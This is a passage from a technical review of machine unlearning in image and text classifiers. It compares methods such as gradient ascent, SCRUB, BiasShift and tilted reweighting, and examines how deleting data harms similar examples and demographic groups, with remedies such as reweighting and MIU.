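where h′ is the other image's features, ε is the learning rate and p_truck is the car's current probability of "truck". If trucks have features similar to those of cars, the step raises their "truck" logits too. The cut-off in the nearest-class test then rises, and cars can remain below it even as their own "truck" logits increase.

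The step also depends on the remaining labels already having unequal probabilities. In *An Illusion of Unlearning?*, Gao, Unal and colleagues (2026) analysed an idealised network in which all categories are equally far apart and the features stay fixed. They proved that gradient ascent reverses the forgotten category's weight vector and adds a share of that category's average features to the vector of each remaining category. In their formula, an image from the forgotten category gets the same score for every remaining label. Real categories are not equally far apart, but the differences can be small. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues reported that in one ResNet-18 model, the final-layer weights for "car" had a cosine similarity of 0.937 with those for "truck", 0.922 with "ship" and 0.919 with "airplane".

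Changing only the final layer can be enough to produce forgetting. When Gao and colleagues restricted NegGrad+ and SCRUB to that layer, both still reduced accuracy on a CIFAR-10 category to zero. They also tested the methods on whole networks, then fitted a new final layer using images from all ten categories, including the forgotten one. The new layer correctly classified 75% of forgotten images after SCRUB, 67% after NegGrad+ and 62% after singular-value editing, compared with 77% in a retrained network that had never seen the category. All of these methods therefore left features that could support several ways of relabelling the forgotten images.

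Training on the retain set influences which way prevails. Ordinary training on trucks strengthens the link between truck-like features and the label "truck", and there are no cars in the training data to limit this. That would move cars towards "truck", which fits fine-tuning's high score. NegGrad+ includes this kind of training and usually gives it most of the weight, so it might behave more like fine-tuning than gradient ascent does.

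SCRUB's retain loss instead trains the student to reproduce all of the teacher's probabilities on trucks, including the small probability that a truck is a car. This may preserve the original boundary between trucks and cars, a boundary that a retrained model never learns. That could explain SCRUB's low score, but testing it would require running SCRUB with and without that part of the loss and counting the labels that cars receive each time.

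### Forgetting by lowering one number

Some of these complications disappear if a method changes only the forgotten label's logit. In most classifiers, the final layer computes each logit as

w_k · h + b_k,

where w_k is a weight vector and b_k, the bias, is a constant that does not depend on the image. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Classification-Head Bias in Class-Level Machine Unlearning*, made networks forget a category by subtracting a number between 10 and 25 from its bias. They call this BiasShift.

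On CIFAR-10, the edit reduced accuracy on the forgotten category from 93.2% to zero, while accuracy on the others rose from 95.5% to 96.1%. It took 0.018 seconds, compared with about 33 minutes for retraining. On CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, accuracy on the forgotten category also fell to zero, and accuracy on the others changed by less than 0.1 percentage points.

If the subtraction is large enough, BiasShift relabels images exactly as deleting the label would. Each affected image gets its second-ranked label, as with Prompt Erasure in CLIP. The small gain on retained categories has the same cause as the much larger gain for old women in the CLIP experiment.

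BiasShift leaves the label in the model, so anyone with access to the model can restore it by adding back the number that was subtracted from its bias. They can also tell from the unusually low bias which category the developer tried to remove. Deleting the output removes that category's weights and bias but leaves the earlier layers unchanged.

Zheng and colleagues present BiasShift as a warning about accuracy tests, similar to the one from Kodge and colleagues, rather than as a serious method. They also show why ordinary training pushes biases in this direction. Each training step lowers the bias of every label that is wrong for the current image. If a category is missing from the training data, its label is always wrong, so its bias keeps falling. This also happens during retraining and fine-tuning.

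But lowering the bias explains only a small part of how NegGrad+ and SCRUB forget. Zheng and colleagues published a stability score for each model, from which we can calculate how far the forgotten category's bias lies from the average of the others. For one forgotten CIFAR-10 category, the results are:

| Model | Distance from average bias | Accuracy on forgotten category |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.03 | 93.2% |
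| Retrained | 0.16 | 0% |
| NegGrad+ | 0.14 | 8.1% |
| SCRUB | 0.64 | 0% |
| BiasShift | 15.0 | 0% |

SCRUB lowered the bias about four times as far as retraining did, but a drop of 0.64 only roughly halves the odds of the forgotten label against any other. If a model gives a car 99% for "car" and 1% for "truck", the "car" logit has to fall by about 4.6 relative to the "truck" logit before the label changes. Most of the change must therefore come from the weights. Changing the weights affects each image differently, so NegGrad+ and SCRUB won't necessarily give an image the label that ranked second in the original model.

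These results also suggest that SCRUB may have been poorly tuned in the nearest-class comparison. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, SCRUB slightly improved accuracy on the retained CIFAR-10 categories, from 95.5% to 95.7%. In Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues' experiment with the same type of network, it reduced accuracy from 94.7% to 91.1%, averaged over ten forgotten categories. SCRUB depends heavily on tuning, so a better-tuned version might also relabel the forgotten images differently.

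### Is the second choice the right label?

Deleting a label divides its probability among the other labels in proportion to their existing probabilities. In the earlier example, the car's remaining probabilities of 15%, 4% and 1% become 75%, 20% and 5%. Whether this matches retraining seems to depend on the network.

In Baumhauer and colleagues' small networks, the average probabilities for airplanes after normalisation closely matched those of retrained networks. Normalisation doesn't alter the probabilities, so deletion alone would have matched equally well. In Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues' ResNet-18 models, however, retrained networks favoured the neighbouring categories much more strongly than deletion would, both for cars and for frogs. These results may not conflict, because the small networks classified only about 69% of images correctly, compared with about 95% for ResNet-18.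 A highly accurate network gives its second-ranked category very little probability, and such small values may be a weaker guide to what the network would have learned without the deleted category.

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues propose a correction called tilted reweighting. It first divides the forgotten label's probability as deletion would, giving each remaining label k a probability r_k. It then favours labels that resemble the forgotten one:

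new probability of k = r_k exp(β s_k) / (sum of r_j exp(β s_j) over the remaining labels j).

Here s_k is the similarity between label k and the forgotten label, and β controls how strongly similarity affects the probabilities. When β is zero, the probabilities are the same as after deletion. If "truck", "ship" and "plane" have similarities to "car" of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and β is 10, their probabilities change from 75%, 20% and 5% to 89%, 9% and 2%.

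The researchers calculate the similarities by comparing the labels' weight vectors in the final layer and rescaling the results to add up to one. They then train the network to produce the tilted probabilities on forgotten images and the correct labels on retained images. Tilted reweighting is therefore a gradient-based method, but it has a specific target for the forgotten images.

In the nearest-class test, the gradient-based method scored 83.6% for cars (retraining scored 90.1%), 71.3% for the digit 8 (74.6%) and 71.4% for beavers (74.9%). Averaged over all ten CIFAR-10 categories, it scored 95.8%, close to retraining's 95.3%. It also kept accuracy on the retained categories at 94.3%. A gradient-based method can therefore match retraining on this test more closely than singular-value editing does.

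The researchers designed the method with this test in mind, so its success is less surprising than success on an unrelated test would be. That success also depends on choosing β well. In separate runs on cars, the score rose from 47.2% with β at zero to 82.1% at 10 and 98.6% at 20. The highest score overshoots the retrained model's by more than eight points, though the researchers describe it as the strongest protection against the attack. Accuracy on the retained categories also fell to 77.7%. The researchers proved that a positive β brings the probabilities closer to those of a retrained model, as long as the right value is positive and the chosen value does not exceed it by too much. Finding the right value requires a retrained model, so they used 10 throughout.

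Images from a forgotten class sometimes spread across several labels instead of all moving to the nearest neighbouring class. After the method removed willow trees from a CIFAR-100 model, the model labelled 25% of the willow images as palm trees, 17% as forests and 14% as oaks. The other 44% were spread across other labels, so a test that checks only one neighbour would miss most of the changes.

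The similarities in tilted reweighting also describe whole categories, not individual images. Calculating them separately for each image lowered the score for cars from 82.1% to 65.6%. If applied to CLIP's four labels, the better-scoring category-level version would tilt every young woman's probabilities by the same factors, probably towards "old woman". That might imitate a retrained model well, but it would also train the model to give young women the wrong label.

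## Are groups that resemble the forgotten one harmed more?

Gradient ascent usually does more harm to groups that resemble the forgotten one. In several experiments, retained examples that resembled the forget set lost far more accuracy than the rest, even when average accuracy hardly changed. The evidence on NegGrad+ and SCRUB is more limited and less consistent, and gradient-free edits follow other patterns. Most of the experiments involve objects, animals or text, so applying their results to demographic groups requires some inference.

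Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Forgetting Has Neighbors*, call the harm to examples that resemble the forgotten ones "localized collateral forgetting". They count only the damage that retraining without the forgotten data would not have caused. They measure resemblance by comparing the vectors that the model computes for two examples, since two pictures can differ in every pixel and still have similar vectors.

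### Why gradient ascent spreads to similar examples

The simplest result is for linear regression, which predicts a number from the dot product of the weights and an example's features. To forget one training example x_f, gradient ascent adds a multiple of x_f to the weights at each step. The prediction for another example x_q therefore changes in proportion to x_q · x_f.

With a large training set, the expected squared error on a retained example exceeds the retrained model's by about

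(x_q · x_f)² × c × σ²,

where σ² is the variance of the noise in the data. The factor c is the same for every retained example. If x_f has length one, then after T steps with learning rate ε,

c = ((1 + 2ε)^T − 1)².

Suppose ε is 0.05 and σ² is 0.1. Two retained examples then suffer the following extra error:

| Retained example | Dot product with x_f | After 10 steps | After 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
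| Close | 0.9 | 0.21 | 2.66 |
| Distant | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.30 |

Noise alone causes an error of about 0.1, so ten steps roughly triple the error on the close example and barely change it on the distant one. Unlearning adds nine times as much error to an example that is three times as similar to the forgotten one, however many steps the developer takes.

Because the dot product is squared, an example with a value of −0.9 is harmed as much as one with 0.9. In this model, the harm depends on how strongly an example aligns with the forgotten one, in either direction.

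Dolgova and Stich derived a similar result for random labelling, which trains the model to give forgotten examples random labels. If the model forgets many examples at once, the damage depends on how much of x_q lies in the span of their vectors.

### Why training on the retain set may not repair the damage

NegGrad+ and SCRUB also train on the retain set to limit damage. Dolgova and Stich analysed this remedy for random labelling, in a model with at least as many features as training examples. They proved that full training on the retain set can restore agreement with the retrained model on every retained training example, but that the two models can still differ on new examples nearby.

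A case with two features shows why. The retained example r = (1, 0) has a score of 2, and the forgotten example is f = (0.8, 0.6). A model retrained on r alone has weights (2, 0) and gives f a score of 1.6. Random labels for f, half positive and half negative, push its score to 0 instead. Only the weights (2, −2.67) give r a score of 2 and f a score of 0.

| Example | Retrained score | Unlearned score |
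|---|---|---|
| r, in the retain set | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| New example halfway between r and f | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| New example close to f | 1.64 | 0.2 |

To detect this damage, an auditor needs examples that the model never trained on, because the damage would not show up in an audit of the retained training data.

The proof doesn't cover NegGrad+ or SCRUB, but the same arithmetic suggests they could do worse. If a method held r at 2 and drove f down to −2, the halfway example would score 0. Gradient ascent has no natural stopping point, so NegGrad+ could reach such values if it ran long enough.

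### Experiments with digits and couches

Dolgova and Stich first removed the digit 9 from a model trained on MNIST, repeating the experiment ten times. Compared with retraining, both gradient ascent and random labelling did more damage to the digits whose vectors were closer to those of 9.

They then deleted half the couch pictures from the training data of a CIFAR-100 model. A retrained model can still learn about couches from the other half, so a good method should not change the model's accuracy on those pictures. The table shows the average percentage accuracy over five runs. "New couches" are test images.

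| Method | Deleted couches | Retained couches | New couches | All retained images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 47.4 | 99.7 | 49.6 | 99.9 |
| Gradient ascent | 68.6 | 66.6 | 31.0 | 98.6 |
| Random labelling | 73.2 | 88.2 | 50.2 | 94.6 |
| Fine-tuning | 79.0 | 95.2 | 58.6 | 94.1 |
| Local teacher | 53.4 | 97.4 | 43.0 | 99.4 |

Gradient ascent lowered the model's score on the retained couch images by 33 points, but the average over all retained images fell by only 1.3. The model ended up slightly worse on the retained couches than on the deleted ones, so it had become worse at couches in general instead of forgetting particular images. In the same test on five other classes, gradient ascent lowered the score by 28 to 43 points on retained images of the class and by 22 to 31 points on new ones.

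Random labelling fits the theory less well. Its running time suggests that it included training on the retain set, yet it lowered accuracy on retained images of couches and not on new ones. The theory describes a model at the end of training, and this one had not yet relearned all its retained images. It also still recognised many deleted couches, and what it had learned from them probably helped with new ones. On the other five classes, random labelling lowered accuracy on new images by 4 to 10 points.

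### Soft labels from a local teacher

Dolgova and Stich attribute much of the damage to the targets that a method sets for forgotten examples. Random labels teach the model to give answers that a retrained model would not. The retrained model's probabilities would be ideal targets.

Their remedy, the "local teacher" in the table, approximates those probabilities. They train a small network on the 1,000 retained images most similar to the deleted ones, then use its probabilities for the deleted images as soft labels. The original model trains on the deleted images with these labels, together with the retain set. The whole process took 227 seconds, compared with 1,559 for retraining.

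The result depends heavily on which images the teacher is trained on. When it was trained on 1,000 random retained images, which would include only about five couches, the final model recognised 20.0% of the deleted couches. The retrained model recognised 47.4%, so the final model had forgotten too much.

The remedy protects retained training images better than new ones. In all six classes, accuracy on new images of the affected class was 5 to 13 points lower than after retraining. When the researchers deleted 90% of the couches, accuracy on the retained couches was also 23 points lower. The method works best if the deleted images are alike, because it searches around their average. If the photographs deleted from a hair-colour model came disproportionately from one group, they would include several hair colours, and the method might need a separate search for each cluster of photographs.

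### Do NegGrad+ and SCRUB do the same?

Dolgova and Stich tested neither method. The earlier *What makes unlearning hard and what to do about it* (Zhao, Kurmanji and colleagues, 2024) did, and it is often cited as evidence that overlap between the forget and retain sets makes unlearning harder. On CIFAR-10, NegGrad+'s overall score fell from 0.94 at low overlap to 0.80 at high overlap. But this score combines forgetting with retention, and the original model's score fell even further without any unlearning. At high overlap, NegGrad+ still classified 99.97% of retained images correctly and lost points mainly for forgetting too little.

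Language models provide better evidence. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained six small models on Wikipedia, using a technique that separated biology from other knowledge to a different degree in each. They then made every model forget biology with a weighted form of gradient ascent plus training on the retain set, which is close to NegGrad+. When the models had forgotten biology equally, the one with the most overlap had lost about four times as much performance on retained topics as the most separated models. The ratio was about the same for medicine, chemistry and earth science, which the researchers left out of the retain set. All six models had the same data and unlearning method, so this is good evidence that overlap causes damage, although the training technique may have changed the models in other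 ways.

*What Should LLMs Forget* (Xu, Qu et al., October 2026) reported that a language model's answers to retained questions changed more after unlearning if the questions were closer to the forget set. The researchers also tested gradient difference, the language-model version of NegGrad+, on facts about well-known people. The model's score on the target facts fell from 76.9 to 68.8, and its score on neighbouring facts fell from 87.6 to 81.4. Its general knowledge score stayed at about 63. The score on neighbouring facts fell about three-quarters as much as the score on target facts, but without a retrained model for comparison, we can't tell how much of that loss was avoidable.

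Xu and colleagues reduced the damage their method caused by training more often on the retained examples closest to the forget set. In one version, this raised the score on neighbouring facts from 61.6 to 67.7. A developer using NegGrad+ could sample the retain set the same way.

For SCRUB, the most relevant results come from Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning under Retain-Forget Entanglement*. They trained a network to sort CIFAR-100 into 20 broad categories, then made it forget aquarium fish but not the other fish. They also tested Selective Synaptic Dampening, which shrinks selected weights without further training. These are the accuracies on test images, in percentages:

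| Method | Aquarium fish | Other fish | Other categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 90.0 | 80.0 | 85.3 |
| Gradient ascent | 56.0 | 59.0 | 80.6 |
| SCRUB | 7.0 | 54.8 | 75.4 |
| Selective Synaptic Dampening | 33.0 | 39.3 | 67.2 |

With SCRUB, the other fish lost 25 points and the other categories lost 10. Selective Synaptic Dampening, which edits weights directly, forgot less and harmed both groups more. It also forgot less and did more harm to similar classes when a vision transformer had to forget dogs but not other mammals.

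This task is especially likely to harm similar groups, because all the fish share one label. A retrained model would probably still call many aquarium fish "fish", but the researchers wanted accuracy on them to be as low as possible. Even so, their gradient-based method reduced accuracy on aquarium fish to 2.3% and kept it at 78.2% on the other fish. The method first raises the forget loss while protecting the unrelated categories, then restores performance on the related images with updates chosen to leave the other losses nearly unchanged.

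### How projection affects similar examples

Projection also changes each example according to a dot product. Before rescaling, Refusal Vector lowers an image's score for a label by the product of the image's and the label's components along the removed direction v, so an image with no component along v keeps all its scores.

Gradient ascent moves the weights along the forgotten examples' vectors, including the features they share with everyone else. Refusal Vector uses the difference between two averages, which cancels out shared features. Its effect is also limited because at full strength it removes each component exactly once, whereas the effect of gradient ascent grows with every step.

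As in the regression example, a negative component matters as much as a positive one. This may explain why Refusal Vector lowered accuracy on both groups of men in the CLIP experiment but not on old women, whose photographs were the most similar to young women's. If v mostly points from men towards women, men's photographs have large negative components along it. Suppose an old man's photograph has a component of −0.2 and an old woman's has one of 0.05, while the labels "old man" and "old woman" have components of −0.10 and 0.05. Removing v then cuts the correct label's lead over the other by 0.03 for the man but by less than 0.01 for the woman. Haruna and colleagues did not publish the real components, so this explanation is untested.

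Among other gradient-free methods, Prompt Erasure can't lower accuracy on a retained group, however similar that group is to the forgotten one. Kodge and colleagues' weight edit mainly risks harming similar groups that are missing from its sample of retained data.

### From similar examples to demographic groups

Two of Cheng and colleagues' experiments come closer to demographic groups. In one, a vision transformer sorted CelebA photographs into four categories by gender and smiling. The researchers made it forget some of the women in one category, namely those who were not young and wore no glasses. (The paper's text says that this category was unsmiling women, but a caption says smiling women.) Test accuracy, in percentages, was:

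| Method | Forgotten women | Other women in the category | Other three categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 81.4 | 89.9 | 90.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 91.2 |
| SCRUB | 71.1 | 89.2 | 90.6 |
| Selective Synaptic Dampening | 23.2 | 44.5 | 80.1 |
| Cheng and colleagues' method | 25.5 | 75.1 | 92.4 |

Gradient ascent destroyed accuracy on the whole category, while accuracy on the other three rose slightly. SCRUB did almost no harm, but it also forgot very little. The last two methods forgot similar amounts, and accuracy for the other women fell 15 points with the gradient-based method and 45 points with the direct edit. However, the gradient-based method's developers had specified which women it should protect.

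The other experiment used a classifier of toxic language that had learned to treat every comment about LGBTQ people as harmless. The researchers tried to make it forget the toxic ones. After gradient ascent, accuracy on harmless comments about LGBTQ people fell from 95.5% to 66.6%, so the classifier flagged a third of them as toxic. Accuracy on other comments fell by only nine points. With SCRUB, the classifier forgot less, and accuracy on both kinds of comment fell by about five points, so the comments similar to the forgotten ones were not harmed more than the others.

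In both experiments, the forgotten examples had the same label as their neighbours. In CLIP, young and old women have separate labels, so the harm could become a benefit. If NegGrad+ trained CLIP to stop matching young women's photographs with "young woman", the change would probably spread to old women's photographs, because their vectors are similar. But CLIP had wrongly labelled most old women as young, so a lower score for "young woman" could correct those mistakes, as Prompt Erasure did. Similarity can predict how much a group's scores will change, but whether the change helps or harms the group also depends on how the model labelled its members before unlearning.

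## What happens to a group when many of its members are deleted?

If many members of one demographic group withdraw their data from a classifier's training set, the classifier usually becomes less accurate for that group. Retraining from scratch doesn't prevent this, because the new model has fewer examples of the group to learn from. In the main experiments, the unlearning method SCRUB sometimes made the drop in accuracy much worse and sometimes reduced it, partly because it forgot less of the deleted data.

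### Who asks for deletion?

There is little evidence about who would ask an AI developer to delete their data, but records of similar requests show that some people use such rights more than others. In England, patients can stop the health service from using their records for research and planning. *NHS national data opt-outs* (Tazare, Henderson and colleagues, 2024) reports that plans for a new national database led many people to opt out in June 2021, raising the share of patients who had done so from 2.8% to 5.0%.

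By the end of that month, 5.5% of women and 4.4% of men had opted out. The rate was 6.4% among people in their thirties and 2.8% among people aged 90 or over. It ranged from 2.3% in Doncaster to 11.4% in Oldham, with no clear relation to how deprived an area was. In July 2025 the rate was still higher among women, at 6.2% compared with 4.9% among men, according to *Rapid Access Macular Screening and Evaluation*, which describes a dataset of eye scans.

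These differences hardly change the make-up of a national dataset. Based on Tazare and colleagues' counts, women were 49.9% of all patients and 49.6% of those who had not opted out. A severe skew is more likely in a small dataset, or when people act together. *National data opt out programme* reports that at some doctors' practices every patient had opted out by 2018, so the patients may not have made that choice themselves. Cianfarani and Cohen give the example of a guild of romance authors that votes on whether all its members should request deletion. In their image experiments, deletion requests chosen for their effect on the model did clearly more damage than random ones.

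Requests to remove pages from Google's search results also come disproportionately from certain requesters and countries. Bertram, Bursztein and colleagues (2019), in *Five Years of the Right to be Forgotten*, found that 1,000 of about 500,000 requesters accounted for 16% of the web addresses submitted. Many of these 1,000 were law firms and reputation management services. French internet users submitted 12 addresses per thousand people, compared with about seven in Germany and the UK.

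There is little evidence for the claim, which researchers sometimes make, that wealthy and highly educated people request deletion more often. *Group-robust Machine Unlearning* (De Min, Roy et al., 2025) attributes it to *To Be Forgotten or To Be Fair* (Zhang, Pan et al., 2023), which only cites other work for it. Its source on wealth is a 2001 study of business planning in family firms, published 13 years before the court ruling that established the right to be forgotten in Europe.

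### An early test on tabular data

Zhang and colleagues' own experiments were the first on how unlearning affects fairness. They trained small neural networks to predict people's incomes, whether bank customers would open a deposit account, and whether defendants would reoffend. They compared retraining with SISA, which retrains only the affected parts of a divided model, and with AmnesiacML. During training, AmnesiacML saves the change that each batch of data makes to the weights θ. To delete someone, it subtracts the saved changes from every batch that included them:

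θ → θ − (sum of the changes from the affected batches).

Deleting between 1% and 20% of the records at random had no clear effect on fairness. When half of one group was deleted, such as half of the women or half of the men, retraining changed the fairness measures only slightly, and AmnesiacML stayed close to retraining on every measure. SISA did better on one measure, the ratio between the two groups' rates of favourable decisions, in nine of ten comparisons. But this version of SISA put the records of the people most likely to request deletion in the same parts of the model, so the developer had to know in advance which group would leave.

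AmnesiacML counts as gradient-free here because it edits the weights directly during deletion, although the changes it subtracts came from gradient steps. Its results are the closest available evidence on how a gradient-free method handles group-skewed deletion, but they may not apply to projection, which doesn't use a record of the original training. The test was also fairly mild, since two of the datasets had over 45,000 records and deleting half of a group probably left plenty of examples to learn from.

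### Deleting half of one group

De Min and colleagues ran a harsher test, in which two of the three groups were very small. They trained ResNet-18 on three image datasets and deleted half of one group from each:

- In CelebA, the model predicted whether a person was blond, and the researchers deleted blond men, who were under 1% of the training data.
- In Waterbirds, it distinguished waterbirds from landbirds, and they deleted waterbirds pictured on land. There were only 56 of these among 4,795 training images.
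- In FairFace, it predicted people's ages, and they deleted African Americans aged 20 to 29, one of the dataset's larger groups.

Waterbirds poses a similar problem with birds instead of people. Most waterbirds in the training data appear on water, so a model can learn to rely on the background, just as a CelebA model can learn that blond people are usually women.

Besides SCRUB, the researchers tested two other gradient-based methods. SalUn uses gradients to select the half of the weights that matter most to the forget set, then trains them with random labels for the deleted images. L1-sparse trains only on the retain set, with a penalty that pushes weights towards zero. The table shows accuracy on new test images of the affected group, averaged over three runs, in percentages:

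| | CelebA, blond men | Waterbirds, waterbirds on land | FairFace, African Americans aged 20–29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 40.6 | 56.6 | 71.2 |
| Retrained | 34.4 | 49.4 | 58.7 |
| SCRUB | 35.9 | 41.7 | 61.3 |
| SalUn | 30.6 | 39.3 | 60.3 |
| L1-sparse | 30.4 | 48.8 | 69.4 |

Every method lowered accuracy for the group, but the drop often didn't show in overall accuracy. On CelebA, overall accuracy was 95.9% for the original model, the retrained model and SCRUB.

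Demographic parity, which compares the shares of women and men predicted to be blond, would not have revealed the problem either. The gap between those shares was 18.7 percentage points before retraining and 18.9 afterwards, because blond men are so rare that failing to recognise more of them hardly changes the rate for all men. The gap in true-positive rates, which are calculated only for people who really are blond, grew from 45.3 to 51.0 points.

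The study doesn't list accuracy for blonde women separately, but adding the gap to the accuracy for blond men gives 85.9% before retraining and 85.4% afterwards. The same calculation for waterbirds on water gives 92.7% and 92.8%. Retraining therefore harmed the group that had lost data and left its closest counterpart almost unchanged. We can't do this calculation for SCRUB from the published results, so we don't know whether it affected the counterparts.

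A group's size matters as well as the share of it deleted. In a separate CelebA test, the researchers deleted up to 90% of blond men and of non-blonde women at the same time. Accuracy for the women changed little, even though their share of the data fell from 44% to 7%. Accuracy for the men dropped by about 20 points as their share fell from 0.8% to 0.1%.

Spreading the deletion over many groups also reduces the skew. When the researchers deleted half the members of 25 FairFace groups, retraining lowered accuracy on the affected groups by 6 points, compared with 12.5 points when they deleted half of one group. Like the image models, a text classifier lost accuracy on the affected group, which fell from 59.3% to 50.8% after retraining and to 47.6% after SCRUB. *Unlearning Under Imbalance*, a later paper by some of the same researchers, extends the question to models that handle both images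 and text.

### How much of the loss comes from the method?

Comparing the retrained model with the original gives the effect of losing the data, and comparing SCRUB with the retrained model gives the effect of the method. De Min and colleagues repeated the experiments with 10% and 90% of the group deleted, which gives these changes in the group's accuracy, in percentage points:

| Share of group deleted | Source of change | CelebA | Waterbirds | FairFace |
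|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Losing the data | −2.3 | −0.2 | −2.6 |
| | SCRUB | +1.0 | −13.1 | +1.4 |
| 50% | Losing the data | −6.2 | −7.2 | −12.5 |
| | SCRUB | +1.5 | −7.7 | +2.6 |
| 90% | Losing the data | −15.7 | −14.2 | −31.9 |
| | SCRUB | +0.9 | −16.6 | +11.6 |

On CelebA, SCRUB was within two points of retraining each time. This is not a clear difference, because there were three runs and results typically varied by one or two points between them. Almost all the harm to blond men came from losing their data.

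On FairFace, SCRUB appears to protect the group, but it also forgot less. With half the group deleted, it still predicted age correctly for 65.4% of the people in the deleted photographs, compared with 57.8% for the retrained model and 79.0% for the original. With 90% deleted, the gap between SCRUB and the retrained model on the deleted photographs grew from about 8 points to 14, and SCRUB was less accurate than the retrained model on the rest of the data. L1-sparse had the highest group accuracy when half the group was deleted, but it also forgot the least, with 74.1% accuracy on the deleted photographs. Because the methods did not forget equally, some of the apparent protection on FairFace may come from the remaining influence of the deleted data.

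Waterbirds shows the opposite problem. There, 10% of the group was only five images. Retraining without them barely changed the group's accuracy, but SCRUB lowered it by 13 points more than retraining did, and SalUn by 24 points more. Stronger forgetting doesn't explain SCRUB's result. When half the group was deleted, SCRUB forgot less about the deleted images than retraining did, yet harmed the group more. It recognised 60.7% of the deleted images and 41.7% of new images from the same group, compared with 52.4% and 49.4% for the retrained model. The forgetting figures are rough because only 28 images were deleted.

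De Min and colleagues suggest that such small forget sets add noise to the gradients and to the running averages that the network uses to rescale its activations. The effect of gradient methods on examples similar to the deleted ones may also contribute. SCRUB and SalUn both train the model to change its answers for the deleted waterbirds, which look like the remaining ones. L1-sparse has no such step, and it scored 57.9% after the five-image deletion, about the same as retraining.

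However, this explanation doesn't cover every dataset. On CelebA, L1-sparse scored 8 points below retraining after a 10% deletion, while SCRUB scored one point above retraining. L1-sparse may have scored lower because its penalty on weights removes features that help with only a few people, but the study doesn't test this.

### Giving the remaining members more weight

A model that matched the retrained one would also lose accuracy on blond men. De Min and colleagues therefore aim instead to remove the deleted data while keeping each group's original accuracy. In their simplest remedy, the model trains more often on the group's remaining members.

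For each group g, let

α_g = (group's frequency in the original data) / (group's frequency in the retain set).

The probability of choosing example i at a training step is then

P(i) = α for i's group / (sum of α over all retained examples).

Suppose a dataset has 1,000 photographs, 100 of blond men and 900 of other people, and 50 of the blond men withdraw theirs. Using counts as frequencies, α is 100/50 = 2 for blond men and 900/900 = 1 for everyone else. Over the remaining photographs, α sums to 50 × 2 + 900 × 1 = 1,000, so training samples each remaining photograph of a blond man with probability 2/1,000 and each other photograph with probability 1/1,000. Blond men then make up 10% of what the model is trained on, as they did before the deletion.

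The same weights can be used when retraining from scratch and in the retain steps of a method such as SCRUB. This table shows the affected group's accuracy without and with reweighting, after deleting half the group:

| | CelebA | Waterbirds | FairFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 40.6 | 56.6 | 71.2 |
| Retrained | 34.4 → 41.3 | 49.4 → 51.6 | 58.7 → 69.6 |
| SCRUB | 35.9 → 43.0 | 41.7 → 44.3 | 61.3 → 70.2 |
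| SalUn | 30.6 → 41.1 | 39.3 → 39.0 | 60.3 → 63.7 |
| L1-sparse | 30.4 → 34.8 | 48.8 → 53.7 | 69.4 → 67.0 |

On the two face datasets, reweighting restored SCRUB to about the original accuracy. When deletion was more severe, with 90% of the group removed, reweighting raised SCRUB's accuracy from 26.3% to 39.3% on CelebA and from 48.7% to 64.4% on FairFace.

Reweighting helped less on Waterbirds because it repeats the remaining examples but can't replace the information in the deleted ones. After a 90% deletion, only six waterbirds on land remained, so the model saw each about nine times as often as before. It could memorise those six images without getting better at recognising new ones. Reweighting raised the retrained model's accuracy by just 1.3 points.

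Reweighting also relies on the people who stay resembling those who leave. De Min and colleagues deleted members of each group at random, so this was true in their experiments. Real requests might come mostly from a group's younger members, for example, and reweighting would then give extra influence to the older ones. Tazare and colleagues make a similar point about health research, where people who opt out may differ from the rest in ways that researchers can't measure. Reweighting also requires a group label for every retained example, which developers often don't have and may not want to collect.

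Reweighting tends to raise accuracy on the deleted images too. On CelebA, the retrained model's accuracy on them rose from 31.3% to 39.7%. The model never trained on those images, so the gain came from getting better at recognising blond men in general. A developer who uses accuracy on deleted data to test forgetting therefore needs to compare it with accuracy on new images from the same group.

The researchers also tried group-DRO, a training method that gives extra weight to whichever group the model currently performs worst on. Retraining with it raised accuracy to 63.1% on blond men and 83.1% on waterbirds on land, both far above the original. They still preferred reweighting, partly because group-DRO raised accuracy on deleted images so much that it would be a confusing target for unlearning methods. That is a good reason not to use it as a benchmark, but blond men still benefited from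 it. On FairFace, which has many more groups, group-DRO reduced accuracy both for the affected group and overall.

### Forgetting the link between features and groups

De Min and colleagues also designed a gradient-based method called MIU, for "mutual information-aware machine unlearning". Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing helps to predict another. Here, the two things are an image's features (the internal vector z that the network computes) and its group g, such as "blond man". If the features don't help to predict the group, the mutual information is zero.

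It is hard to calculate mutual information exactly, so a small second network T estimates it. T gives each pair of features and group a score, and the estimate is

M = (average of T over true pairs) − log(average of exp(T) over shuffled pairs).

A true pair matches an image with its own group, and a shuffled pair matches it with a randomly chosen group. T learns to make M as large as possible. If the features contain no information about the group, T can't distinguish the two kinds of pair, and M can't rise above zero.

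MIU then trains the main network to minimise the sum of three terms:

- the usual classification loss on the reweighted retain set
- M on the forget set
- λ times the squared difference between M for the new model and M for the original, both on the reweighted retain set.

The second term makes the model forget by minimising mutual information, which De Min and colleagues show is equivalent to gradient ascent on a classifier that predicts the group. MIU therefore makes "blond man" harder to predict from the deleted photographs, whereas ordinary gradient ascent would only make the model worse at predicting "blond". The third term is meant to stop the forgetting from changing how the model represents the groups in the retained data. As with SCRUB, the forget steps stop partway through training, after five of the ten epochs.

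When both methods used reweighting, MIU was much more accurate than SCRUB on the affected group in Waterbirds (53.7% vs. 44.3%). It was no better on the two datasets of people, CelebA (41.3% vs. 43.0%) and FairFace (70.3% vs. 70.2%), where reweighting was enough without MIU. After a 90% deletion on CelebA, SCRUB with reweighting did better than MIU with reweighting (39.3% vs. 34.3%).

On Waterbirds, MIU scored 53.8% even without reweighting. Like SCRUB, it trains on the deleted images, so training on a small forget set doesn't have to cause as much harm as SCRUB did. The training objective seems to matter.

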